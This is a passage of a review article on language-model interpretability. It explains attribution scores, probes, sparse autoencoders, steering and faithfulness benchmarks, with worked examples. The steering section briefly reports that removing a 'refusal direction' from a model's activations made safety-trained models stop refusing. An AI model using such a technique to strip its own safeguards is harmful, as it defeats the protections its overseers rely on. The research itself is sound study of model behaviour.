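# Combining token-level and representation-level attribution in language models

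## Two ways to explain an output, and how explanations are tested

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. For a language model, researchers look for the explanation in the prompt or in the model's internal activity. Token-level attribution scores each word of the prompt by its influence on the output. For example, if the model wrote "Paris", the word "France" in the prompt might get a high score. Representation-level analysis explains the output by the patterns of activity that form inside the model as it processes the prompt. In the same example, a pattern that stands for a country might have raised the probability of "Paris".

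Both token-level and representation-level explanations can mislead. A word can affect the output yet receive a low attribution score, and an internal pattern can track a concept perfectly while having no effect on the output. Researchers have therefore begun to combine the two approaches. This raises the question of whether the combination has higher fidelity (often called "faithfulness" in the literature), meaning that it more closely matches what caused the output. It also raises the question of whether a more faithful explanation helps anyone change the model's behaviour as intended. Answering either question requires definitions and tests.

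### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works with tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a paragraph, the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a running sum. The model looks up a vector $x_i^0$, a long list of numbers, for the token at each position $i$. Each layer $l$ then adds two more vectors to it:

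$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

The attention block, $\mathrm{Attn}^l$, computes a weighted sum over the current and earlier positions, and only this block moves information between positions. The feed-forward block, $\mathrm{FFN}^l$, transforms each position separately. The vector $x_i^l$ is the representation of position $i$ at layer $l$, and its entries are the activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one number $z_w$, called a logit, for each vocabulary token $w$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $P(w) = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$.

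Because each block only adds to the sum, a token's logit is also a sum, with one term per component (ignoring a rescaling step). Attention further mixes information across positions at each layer, so in the upper layers the vector at the position of "France" also carries information from other words. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on attribution, therefore warns against using raw attention weights to score the words of the prompt. The weights show which positions a single layer drew from, but the vectors at those positions already combined information from several words.

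### Scoring the words of the prompt

Let $f(x)$ be the logit or probability of the output token under study, given the prompt $x$. The most direct score for token $i$ comes from ablation, which means taking the token out and measuring the change:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

A prompt of $n$ tokens needs $n$ extra runs of the model. The shortened prompts also have gaps, and a model may behave differently on broken text than on normal text.

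Gradient methods avoid the deletions by using a single backward pass to compute the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$, which describes how $f$ would respond to a tiny change in each entry of token $i$'s vector. Researchers reduce this to one number per token by taking the gradient's length, $\lVert\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\rVert$, or its dot product with the vector, $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$. The weakness of these methods is saturation, where $f$ has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero, even for the token that brought $f$ to that level.

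Integrated gradients deal with saturation by starting from a neutral baseline input $x'$, for example one in which every token vector is zero, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real prompt:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores then satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the whole difference in output between the prompt and the baseline. Bau Lab estimates that the method takes about 50 to 300 runs of the model. Choosing a different baseline $x'$ can change the scores dramatically, and the points along the line don't correspond to actual words.

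Shapley values, which come from game theory, reach a similar division by another route. Write $N$ for the set of tokens and $f(S)$ for the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. A token's score is its average contribution over all the subsets to which it could be added:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The number of subsets doubles with every additional token, so in practice software estimates the sum from a sample.

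All of these scores measure which words mattered to the output. A contrastive version measures which words made the model choose one output over another. Ferrando and colleagues give the sentence "A report about the Impressionists has" and ask why the model chose "has" instead of "have". Applying a gradient method to the difference between the two logits removes the effect of anything that raised both equally. But no token score shows how the model got from the words to the output. If a model writes "The key to the cabinets are", attribution can show that "cabinets" pushed it towards "are", but not whether the model treated "cabinets" as the subject or merely matched the nearest noun, which depends on what happened inside the model.

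### Reading and changing the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a representation. To build one for sentiment, researchers collect the representations of positive and negative sentences and train

$$\hat z = \sigma(u\cdot x^l + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $u$ is then a direction in activation space that stands for sentiment. If the probe does well on new sentences, the representation contains the information. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and that an accurate probe gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions.

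A probe finds only what its builders thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. Its motivation is that single entries of the activation vector mostly respond to unrelated inputs, perhaps because models store more concepts than they have dimensions. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a representation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

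$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((x-b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = c\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises using many entries. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, and $c_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is active. Researchers usually read the texts on which a feature is most active and then name it. The copy is never exact, and Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding that the remaining error shifts the model's next-token predictions much more than random noise does.

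Probes and SAEs describe what the activations contain. To learn whether a concept carried an effect, someone has to intervene. In feature ablation, researchers set $c_j$ to zero, or remove a direction $u$ of unit length from the representation,

$$x' = x - (x\cdot u)\,u$$

and let the model finish its run. The change in $f$ is the feature's effect. Zero may be a value that the model never produces on real text, so many experiments substitute the feature's average value or its value from a different prompt.

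Steering uses the same access in order to push. While the model runs, researchers add a vector $v$ to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average representations of two groups of texts, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. In one result that Ferrando and colleagues collect, subtracting a sentiment direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. In another, researchers found a "refusal direction" by comparing representations of harmful and harmless instructions. When they removed it from the output of every component, the safety-trained models stopped refusing. Steering can therefore test an explanation, and it may also serve as a mitigation.

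### A worked example

A model small enough to compute by hand shows how the methods come apart. It has two input tokens, $a$ and $b$, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. One might think of "dreadful" and "awful" in a film review. A single internal feature records whether at least one of them occurs, and the output depends on that feature alone:

$$h = \min(1,\ a+b), \qquad y = 4h$$

With both tokens present, $h = 1$ and $y = 4$. Removing either token alone leaves $h$ at 1 and $y$ at 4, so token ablation gives both a score of zero. The gradient with respect to each token is also zero, because the minimum is flat at $a + b = 2$ and a small change in either token doesn't change $y$. By these scores, neither token influenced the output, even though removing both would reduce $y$ to 0.

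Setting $h$ to zero lowers $y$ by 4, so feature ablation measures the whole effect in one step. Integrated gradients also recover the whole effect. Along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both tokens equal $\alpha$. The gradient with respect to each token is 4 while $\alpha$ is below one half, and 0 after that. Each token's score is the integral, $4 \times \tfrac12 = 2$, and the two scores sum to 4, as completeness requires. Each token's Shapley value is also 2. Adding $a$ to an empty prompt raises $y$ by 4, adding it to a prompt that already has $b$ raises $y$ by 0, and each case has weight one half.

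The scores of 2 and 2 don't fully explain the output, because a different model, $y = 2a + 2b$, gets the same scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values. In that model, deleting one word halves the output. A reader can't tell from the scores alone which model produced them, and so can't predict whether editing one word of the prompt will work. Deleting words in pairs would reveal the difference, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs. A reader who knows that both words feed one capped feature can distinguish the models without testing pairs.

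Now add a second feature, $g = a$, and give it an output weight of zero:

$$y = 4h + 0\cdot g$$

A probe on $g$ predicts perfectly whether $a$ is present, but ablating $g$ or steering along it at any strength leaves $y$ at 4. Someone who used only the probe would find a clean internal representation of the word "dreadful" and wrongly conclude that it affects $y$. Trained models also contain features like this.

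| Method | Question it answers | Result with both tokens present |
|---|---|---|
| Token ablation | Does the output change without this word? | 0 for $a$, 0 for $b$ |
| Gradient | Does the output react to a small change in this word? | 0 for $a$, 0 for $b$ |
| Integrated gradients | What is this word's share of the change from the baseline? | 2 for $a$, 2 for $b$ |
| Shapley value | What does this word add on average? | 2 for $a$, 2 for $b$ |
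| Ablation of $h$ | Does the output depend on this feature? | 4 |
| Probe on $g$ | Does this feature contain the information? | 100% accuracy |
| Ablation of $g$ | Does the output depend on this feature? | 0 |

### Deleting the top words, or keeping only them

Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation for the output of a model with billions of weights, so researchers test explanations by removing tokens or internal features and measuring how the output changes. The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020) established the two standard tests for token scores. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's output falls when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted, which should be a lot if those tokens mattered. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only those tokens are kept. The counterpart for internal features is feature ablation.

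On the toy model, the two token tests give opposite results for an explanation that names $a$ as the important word. Keeping only $a$ preserves the full output of 4, so the explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score, but deleting $a$ changes nothing, so it gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score. Both results are correct, because either word is enough to produce the output and neither is necessary. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore come from a bad explanation or from a prompt that contains redundant evidence.

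Deletion brings a further trouble. A review stripped to a fifth of its words resembles nothing in the model's training data, and the output may move because the text is odd, whichever words are missing. Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler procedure in 2024. Each token has an attribution score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and their test keeps the token's vector with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces it by zeros. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the resulting shift in the model's next-token probabilities, as measured by the Hellinger distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions without overlap). Let $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the shift when the test instead keeps each token with probability $1-s_i$, and $\Delta_0$ the shift when every vector is zero. The soft scores are

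$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with higher values counting as better.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that assigns higher scores keeps more text. Giving every token a score of 1 would keep the entire prompt and earn a perfect Soft-NS of 1 without explaining anything. When Huang and Chan ran the uncorrected test on IMDb film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and reached only 0.089.

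Their correction fixes the amount of text before comparing. For a chosen fraction $\pi$ of words to retain, it raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, picked so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Raising to a power keeps the tokens in the same order and changes only the average. Every method then retains the same expected number of words, and a method with uniform scores turns into random selection. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

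Under the corrected sufficiency test, random scores dropped to last place on both of the main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Over five datasets, they averaged 0.427 on one model and 0.365 on the other, against 0.504 and 0.458 for integrated gradients. The corrected comprehensiveness test separates good scores from bad ones much less well. On Llama-3.1-70B, random scores averaged 0.377 and integrated gradients 0.366. Even on sufficiency, most methods beat random selection only when the test retained more than half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the models need the surrounding context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, comes first on corrected comprehensiveness, but that ranking deserves some caution because they used the same metric to choose how many layers it combines for each model and dataset.

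### Better than random words, and better than plausible ones

Putting random scores in the table as one more method shows how the average explanation compares with chance. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make the comparison for every single prompt. Their test keeps the top 20% of tokens and computes how much of the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

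where $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In their illustration a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left the score is 0.72, and with no input it is 0.50, so the two words retain 0.22 of 0.28, or 79%. The test then draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The share of them that the explanation beats is its win rate, and 50% means chance.

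Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to attention and gradient scores on seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, which they call anti-faithful. That label is harsh for 16 of the 18, whose win rates lie between 40% and 50%, close to chance. The other two fall below 40%. There are also clear failures on single sentences. On the "gorgeous, witty, seductive" review, the gradient method applied to Llama 3.1-8B picked out "a" and lost to every random set.

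The test result also depends on how the unselected words are handled. As an alternative to deleting them, Basu and Chakraborty fill the gaps with text from other examples, so that the input keeps a natural length and look. For attention scores on Llama 3.2 and a logical inference dataset, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filler text. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, it was about 77% with either method. They recommend reporting both figures and trusting a result when the two agree.

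Another test is whether the highlighted words make sense to a person, a property called plausibility. This differs from fidelity because an explanation can look right to a reader and be wrong about the model. Basu and Chakraborty checked whether agreement with people predicts fidelity, using words that human annotators had marked as the reason for each answer in the inference dataset, e-SNLI. They found almost no correlation between overlap with the human-marked words and win rate. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B with both attribution methods, over 351 to 493 examples per combination.

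They conclude that the two properties are orthogonal. Three models and one dataset are a narrow basis for such a general claim, and noise in either measurement would also pull the correlation towards zero. Even without that claim, this evidence gives no reason to trust an attribution map more as an account of the model because it looks sensible.

### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time indicated that regions of the salmon's brain responded to human emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights,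 which has learned nothing. If a method produces a plausible explanation of such a network, the plausibility of its explanations cannot count as evidence about a trained network.

The paper cites results of this kind for nearly every family of methods. Some saliency maps, which are attribution scores for images, still look reasonable after the model's weights are randomised. SAEs find features that seem interpretable even in untrained transformers. But according to Bau Lab's summary of the original study of saliency maps, plain gradients and integrated gradients did change when the weights were randomised, while two other popular techniques failed the test.

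The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concern probes and correlations. One experiment trains a probe for sentiment on each layer of BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews, and trains the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none could be statistically distinguished from those on the random copies. The words themselves reveal much of the sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a probe to detect it. The accuracy of the probes on the trained model therefore showed very little about what BERT had learned.

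The remedy is to treat the random copies as the null hypothesis. With $B$ random networks, each analysed by the same method, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as well as the trained one}\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty random copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, and genuine findings can pass this test. For parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT scored above the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, a probe for the latitude and longitude of place names explained about 45% of the variance from the initial token vectors, before any layer had run. Random layers reduced that to about 38%. The trained layers ended up well above the random ones, and that difference is due to training.

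More than one explanation can beat the random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example similar to the toy model, except that the redundancy is between internal components. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A researcher who tests explanations by keeping some components and zeroing the rest finds three that reproduce the output perfectly: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves $A$ alone and $B$ alone tied. Ablating either component changes nothing, so feature ablation fails here just as token ablation did earlier. Trained transformers behave similarly when their remaining parts make up for an ablated one. A different kind of intervention breaks the tie. Forcing $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which contradicts the explanation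 that only $B$ matters, and forcing $B$ to 1 likewise rules out $A$ alone. It is easy to see which interventions to try with two components, but finding them in a large network, where the redundant paths may depend on the context, is an open problem.

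## Tracing long answers back to the prompt

Most attribution methods score the prompt for one output token at a time. Current models often read thousands of tokens and then write thousands more of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning contains intermediate results that the model reads again as it writes the answer. People tracing an answer usually want to know which part of the prompt led to it, but standard token scores often fail to show this.

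*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives two reasons. One is that scoring a context of $N$ tokens for each of $M$ output tokens takes work proportional to $M \times N$. The paper reports that integrated gradients can need over ten hours for a 5,000-token output.

The other reason is that the reasoning receives most of the attribution. A model that has just written "so x must be 12" mostly relies on that line when it answers "12", so the line gets a high score and the prompt gets a low one. In a pilot experiment, Qwen-3 8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through filler text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring 10% of prompt tokens contained 26% of the relevant ones when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first. The pilot used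 a single example, so it doesn't show how large the problem usually is.

The scores are accurate for direct influence, because the model did rely on its last lines of reasoning, but they don't show where those lines came from.

### Carrying credit back through the reasoning

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call the usual approach row attribution. It scores everything that precedes an output, discards the scores on generated text and keeps those on the prompt. Their method, CAGE, keeps both. It builds a graph whose nodes are the sentences of the prompt and of the model's response. If $T_{ij}$ is the raw score of sentence $j$ for generated sentence $i$, from any attribution method, the arrow from $j$ to $i$ has the weight

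$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij},\,0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},\,0)}$$

The weights of the arrows into each generated sentence therefore sum to 1. To get the total influence of one sentence on another, CAGE multiplies the weights along every path between them and adds up the paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because arrows only run from earlier sentences to later ones.

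Suppose a prompt reads "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "She starts with 12 pens. 12 − 2 = 10. The answer is 10." Made-up direct weights for the three generated sentences might be:

| Generated sentence | "3 boxes of 4 pens" | "gives away 2" | Question | "starts with 12" | "12 − 2 = 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She starts with 12 pens" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | | |
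| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| "The answer is 10" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

For the last sentence, row attribution keeps only the 0.2 on the question and discards the 0.8 on "12 − 2 = 10". After rescaling, the question gets all the credit, and the two sentences that contain the numbers get none.

CAGE instead works out where "12 − 2 = 10" came from. Half of its credit goes to "starts with 12", which passes on $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ to the boxes and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ to the question. Together with the direct weights, that makes 0.45 for the boxes, 0.4 for the gift and 0.15 for the question. The answer inherits 0.8 of each:

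$$\text{boxes: } 0.8\times0.45 = 0.36, \qquad \text{gift: } 0.8\times0.4 = 0.32, \qquad \text{question: } 0.2 + 0.8\times0.15 = 0.32$$

The shares sum to 1, and all three prompt sentences now have a substantial part of the credit.

This scoring simplifies what happens in the model. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that made the output less likely. Forcing the weights to sum to 1 gives the prompt full credit for a sentence that the model wrote mostly from what it learned in training. Walker and Ewetz chose these rules for stability. In their examples, negative scores changed sign repeatedly as they passed through the graph, and unnormalised scores grew until they hid the sentences that mattered.

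The paper tests CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In all 120 comparisons, deleting prompt sentences in the order of CAGE's scores reduced the probability of the original output faster than deleting them in the order of row attribution's scores, with average gains of 11% to 16%. The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 40%, comes from a different test on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. That test counts how many of the original sentences receive a roughly equal share of the credit. It assumes that a model solving the problem should use them all about equally, so it measures plausibility more than fidelity.

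### Scoring a whole span at once

CAGE still needs a separate set of scores for each part of the response, whereas FlashTrace, a method by Pan and colleagues, treats a whole span of output as a single target.

It first runs the model over the full text and saves the representations and attention weights. In each layer, an attention head adds the vector $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$ at position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $v_j$ is a transformed copy of token $j$'s representation. To judge how much a contribution $z$ matters to a resulting vector $y$, FlashTrace computes

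$$\mathrm{prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is high if $y$ would shrink a lot without $z$.

For a span $S$, the method adds up the target vectors and the contributions before it compares them:

$$Y_S = \sum_{i\in S} y_i, \qquad Z_{j\to S} = v_j \sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

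The vector $v_j$ is the same for every target position, so FlashTrace computes it only once. If each vector has $D$ entries, the work per layer falls from about $M N D$ operations to $N(M + D)$. This total still includes $M N$ operations, but each one now adds single numbers instead of operating on vectors with thousands of entries.

Normalising the scores and adding them up over heads and layers gives a distribution of credit $w^{(0)}$ over the prompt and the reasoning. FlashTrace then makes the reasoning the new target, with each of its tokens weighted by the credit it just received, and repeats the calculation to get $w^{(1)}$. Each repetition is a hop. If $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that lands on the reasoning in hop $k$, the final scores for the prompt tokens are

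$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)}_{\text{prompt}} + \dots$$

With the direct weights from the pen example, one hop would give the gift 0.32, the question 0.28 and the boxes 0. The remaining 0.40 would stay on "starts with 12" until a second hop passed it on, which would reproduce CAGE's result. Pan and colleagues use one hop in their main experiments because they found that more hops didn't help.

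Summing first also loses detail. Contributions to different positions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and evidence spread thinly over many words may not stand out. Pan and colleagues advise treating the scores as a coarse guide in such cases. They also note that the proximity score measures how much information flows from a token, not its causal effect, so the method needs deletion tests to support it.

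### How much the recursion helps

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to trace a 5,000-token response back to a 100-token prompt. Information flow routes (IFR), the fastest of the older methods that Pan and colleagues compared on this task, took over 38 minutes, more than 130 times as long. IFR uses the same proximity score but handles each output token separately. FlashTrace's advantage over IFR was much smaller on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts. With 2,048-token contexts, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds and IFR took 5.1. AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network, was faster than both, at 1.2 seconds.

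Pan and colleagues tested fidelity by masking the prompt in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and averaging the probability of the original response over the steps. Lower values are better. On MoreHopQA, another dataset of multi-step questions, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and IFR 0.146. On competition maths problems the scores were closer, at 0.348 for FlashTrace and 0.354 for IFR. The main tests used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so they don't show how well either method explains wrong answers. When Pan and colleagues dropped that filter on HotpotQA, FlashTrace still did better than IFR, with 0.036 against 0.059.

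It's less clear that following the reasoning backwards helped. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace scored 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one hop and 0.133 with three. A second measure, which also checks whether the size of each score matches its effect, improved from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop and returned to 0.209 with three. These numbers are nearly the same, though Pan and colleagues describe the gain from one hop as significant. On this dataset, FlashTrace had almost all of its lead over IFR before the first hop.

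The deletion test may also be poorly suited to detecting the benefit. The recursion is supposed to explain the final answer, but the test measures the probability of the whole response, and most tokens in a long response belong to the reasoning.

Attribution methods can be tested directly by checking whether they find the prompt tokens known to contain the evidence. On four variable-tracking tasks, Pan and colleagues found 51% to 76% of those tokens among FlashTrace's top 10%, and no more than 25% with any older method. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on the released examples. On the two tasks where it also uses a 10% cutoff, FlashTrace with three hops found 72% and 68% of the evidence, while IFR found 81% and 70%. Pan and colleagues had reported 14% and 25% for IFR on those tasks. Liang and colleagues counted only tokens in the body of the passage,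 which could explain much of IFR's higher score if IFR tends to rank the question and instructions highest. Either way, FlashTrace's large lead on this measure depends on how researchers set up the test.

DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues' own method, avoids the absorption problem by explaining the whole response. It runs the model with the original prompt and again with the prompt tokens under study masked, keeping the response text the same. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among the masked tokens. The reasoning text is the same in both runs, so it receives no credit. A negative score means that a token made the response less likely. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best (lowest) deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks, including the maths problems, where it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349. But its scores for the full response can't show which prompt tokens mattered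 for the final answer alone.

### A password in 10,000 tokens of filler

Long prompts cause problems for attribution even when the model doesn't reason. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper from Michigan State University, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password at the end. They first checked that the model answered correctly. A good attribution method should then give all its credit to the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. The hit ratio is the share of credit that these parts receive.

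They compared six existing methods. Two use gradients, TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, and TDD works with the model's distributions over output tokens. AtMan perturbs the attention to each token, and AT2 fits a linear model. These are the hit ratios on Mistral-7B:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
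| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, each of the six methods put more than 94% of its credit on irrelevant text. An example heatmap for AT2 shows much of the misplaced credit on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

However, the hit ratio may understate how useful the methods are in practice. Only about 0.7% of the tokens in the longest prompts are relevant, so tiny scores on thousands of filler words add up to a large total. In 10,000-token prompts, AT2 gives the average relevant token about 8 times the score it would get if all tokens were scored equally, compared with about 3 times in 1,000-token prompts. Relevant tokens therefore stand out more in longer prompts, even though AT2's hit ratio gets worse. Zhang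 and colleagues also deleted the 90% of tokens with the lowest scores from long question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B still answered 56% of the questions correctly when AT2 was used to score the tokens, but only 4% with the uninformative baseline.

Their remedy, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), came from prompts with contradictory passwords. The model preferred the first one, but adding a positive number to the attention scores of the second, before the softmax, could make it switch. ABO therefore gives each prompt token $i$ an adjustable bias $\alpha_i$, shared across all heads and layers, and searches for the values that minimise

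$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $y$ is the output token under study and $x$ is the prompt. The first term favours biases that make $y$ more likely, and the second keeps most of them small. The resulting biases are the attribution scores. They show where extra attention would make $y$ more likely, which may differ from what produced $y$. For example, adding attention to a word that already has the model's full attention might have little effect. ABO also needs a new optimisation for every example, and Zhang and colleagues report that results can vary between runs. Even ABO assigns about 85% of its attribution to filler at 10,000 tokens.

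Better scores helped to change outputs. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, replacing the words that ABO identified as triggers with blanks reduced average toxicity from 0.53 to 0.24. AT2 reduced it to 0.28, despite its much lower hit ratio. Zhang and colleagues took 50 maths problems that a model had misread, selected the overlooked words by hand and increased the attention to them. The model then solved 45. This shows that attention biases can repair such errors, but the experiment did not test whether attribution can find the words to bias.

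### What the model made of the words

One of those problems describes a class of 20 students in which 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model calculated 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop. With more attention on "remaining", it calculated 25% of 16 and correctly answered 60%. The phrase "25%" was essential to both calculations, so a correct token score could be high both times without showing that the model had applied the percentage to different groups.

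In this case the difference is visible in the written reasoning, but often there is no such text. Walker and Ewetz asked a model to list three facts from a prompt and used CAGE to explain the second and third. CAGE also gave credit to the prompt sentence that the model had listed first. They interpret this as the model keeping track of the facts it had already used so it wouldn't repeat them. The same score could arise if the first item had merely set the format for the others, so the scores alone can't settle which explanation is right. Pan and colleagues suggest using token scores to find the relevant parts of a long prompt with little compute, then tracing the internal features active in those parts.

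## Token scores corrected with information from inside the model

Researchers can build information from inside the model into the token score itself, instead of running token-level and representation-level analysis one after the other. The calculation still gives one number per token, but it uses the model's attention weights, activations or output layer. Deleting a word shows only whether the output changed, while the model's internals can also show where the word's effect was lost before reaching the output, so researchers can correct the score.

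### How attention hides redundant words

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes one place where effects get lost. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, $\sum_j s_j V_j$. The weights $s_j$ are the softmax of the head's attention scores $a_j$, so they sum to 1, and lowering one raises the others.

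Suppose a head reads from three positions with scores 4, 4 and 0. The first two carry the same information, like "dreadful" and "awful" in the earlier film review, so both have a value of 1. The third has a value of 0.

| Scores removed | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.991 |
| First | 0, 0.982, 0.018 | 0.982 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing the first score shifts nearly all of its weight to the second position, which supplies the same value, so the output falls by only 0.009. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Removing both scores lowers the output by 0.991.

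Gradients have the same problem. Let $z$ be the logit under study, and let $g_k = \partial z/\partial s_k$ be the amount that $z$ would gain from more attention to position $k$. The gradient for an attention score is then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The first two positions have equal $g$, so they cancel, leaving only the third position in the sum, and its weight is tiny. If $z$ equals the head's output, the gradient for the first score is $0.495 \times 0.009 \approx 0.0045$. Self-repair hides a token's influence on where the model attends. The token also affects the output through its value vector, and that part of the gradient remains.

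Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in real models by searching the most important 1% of attention weights for groups of positions with nearly equal $g$. They found cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. When they ablated the two largest attention scores together in these cases, the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the two separate effects. This confirms the mechanism, but the counts depend on thresholds they chose, and they selected the cases for having the property that causes self-repair. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a typical token score loses.

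### Three changes to the backward pass

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model normally and changes only how the gradient travels backwards through it.

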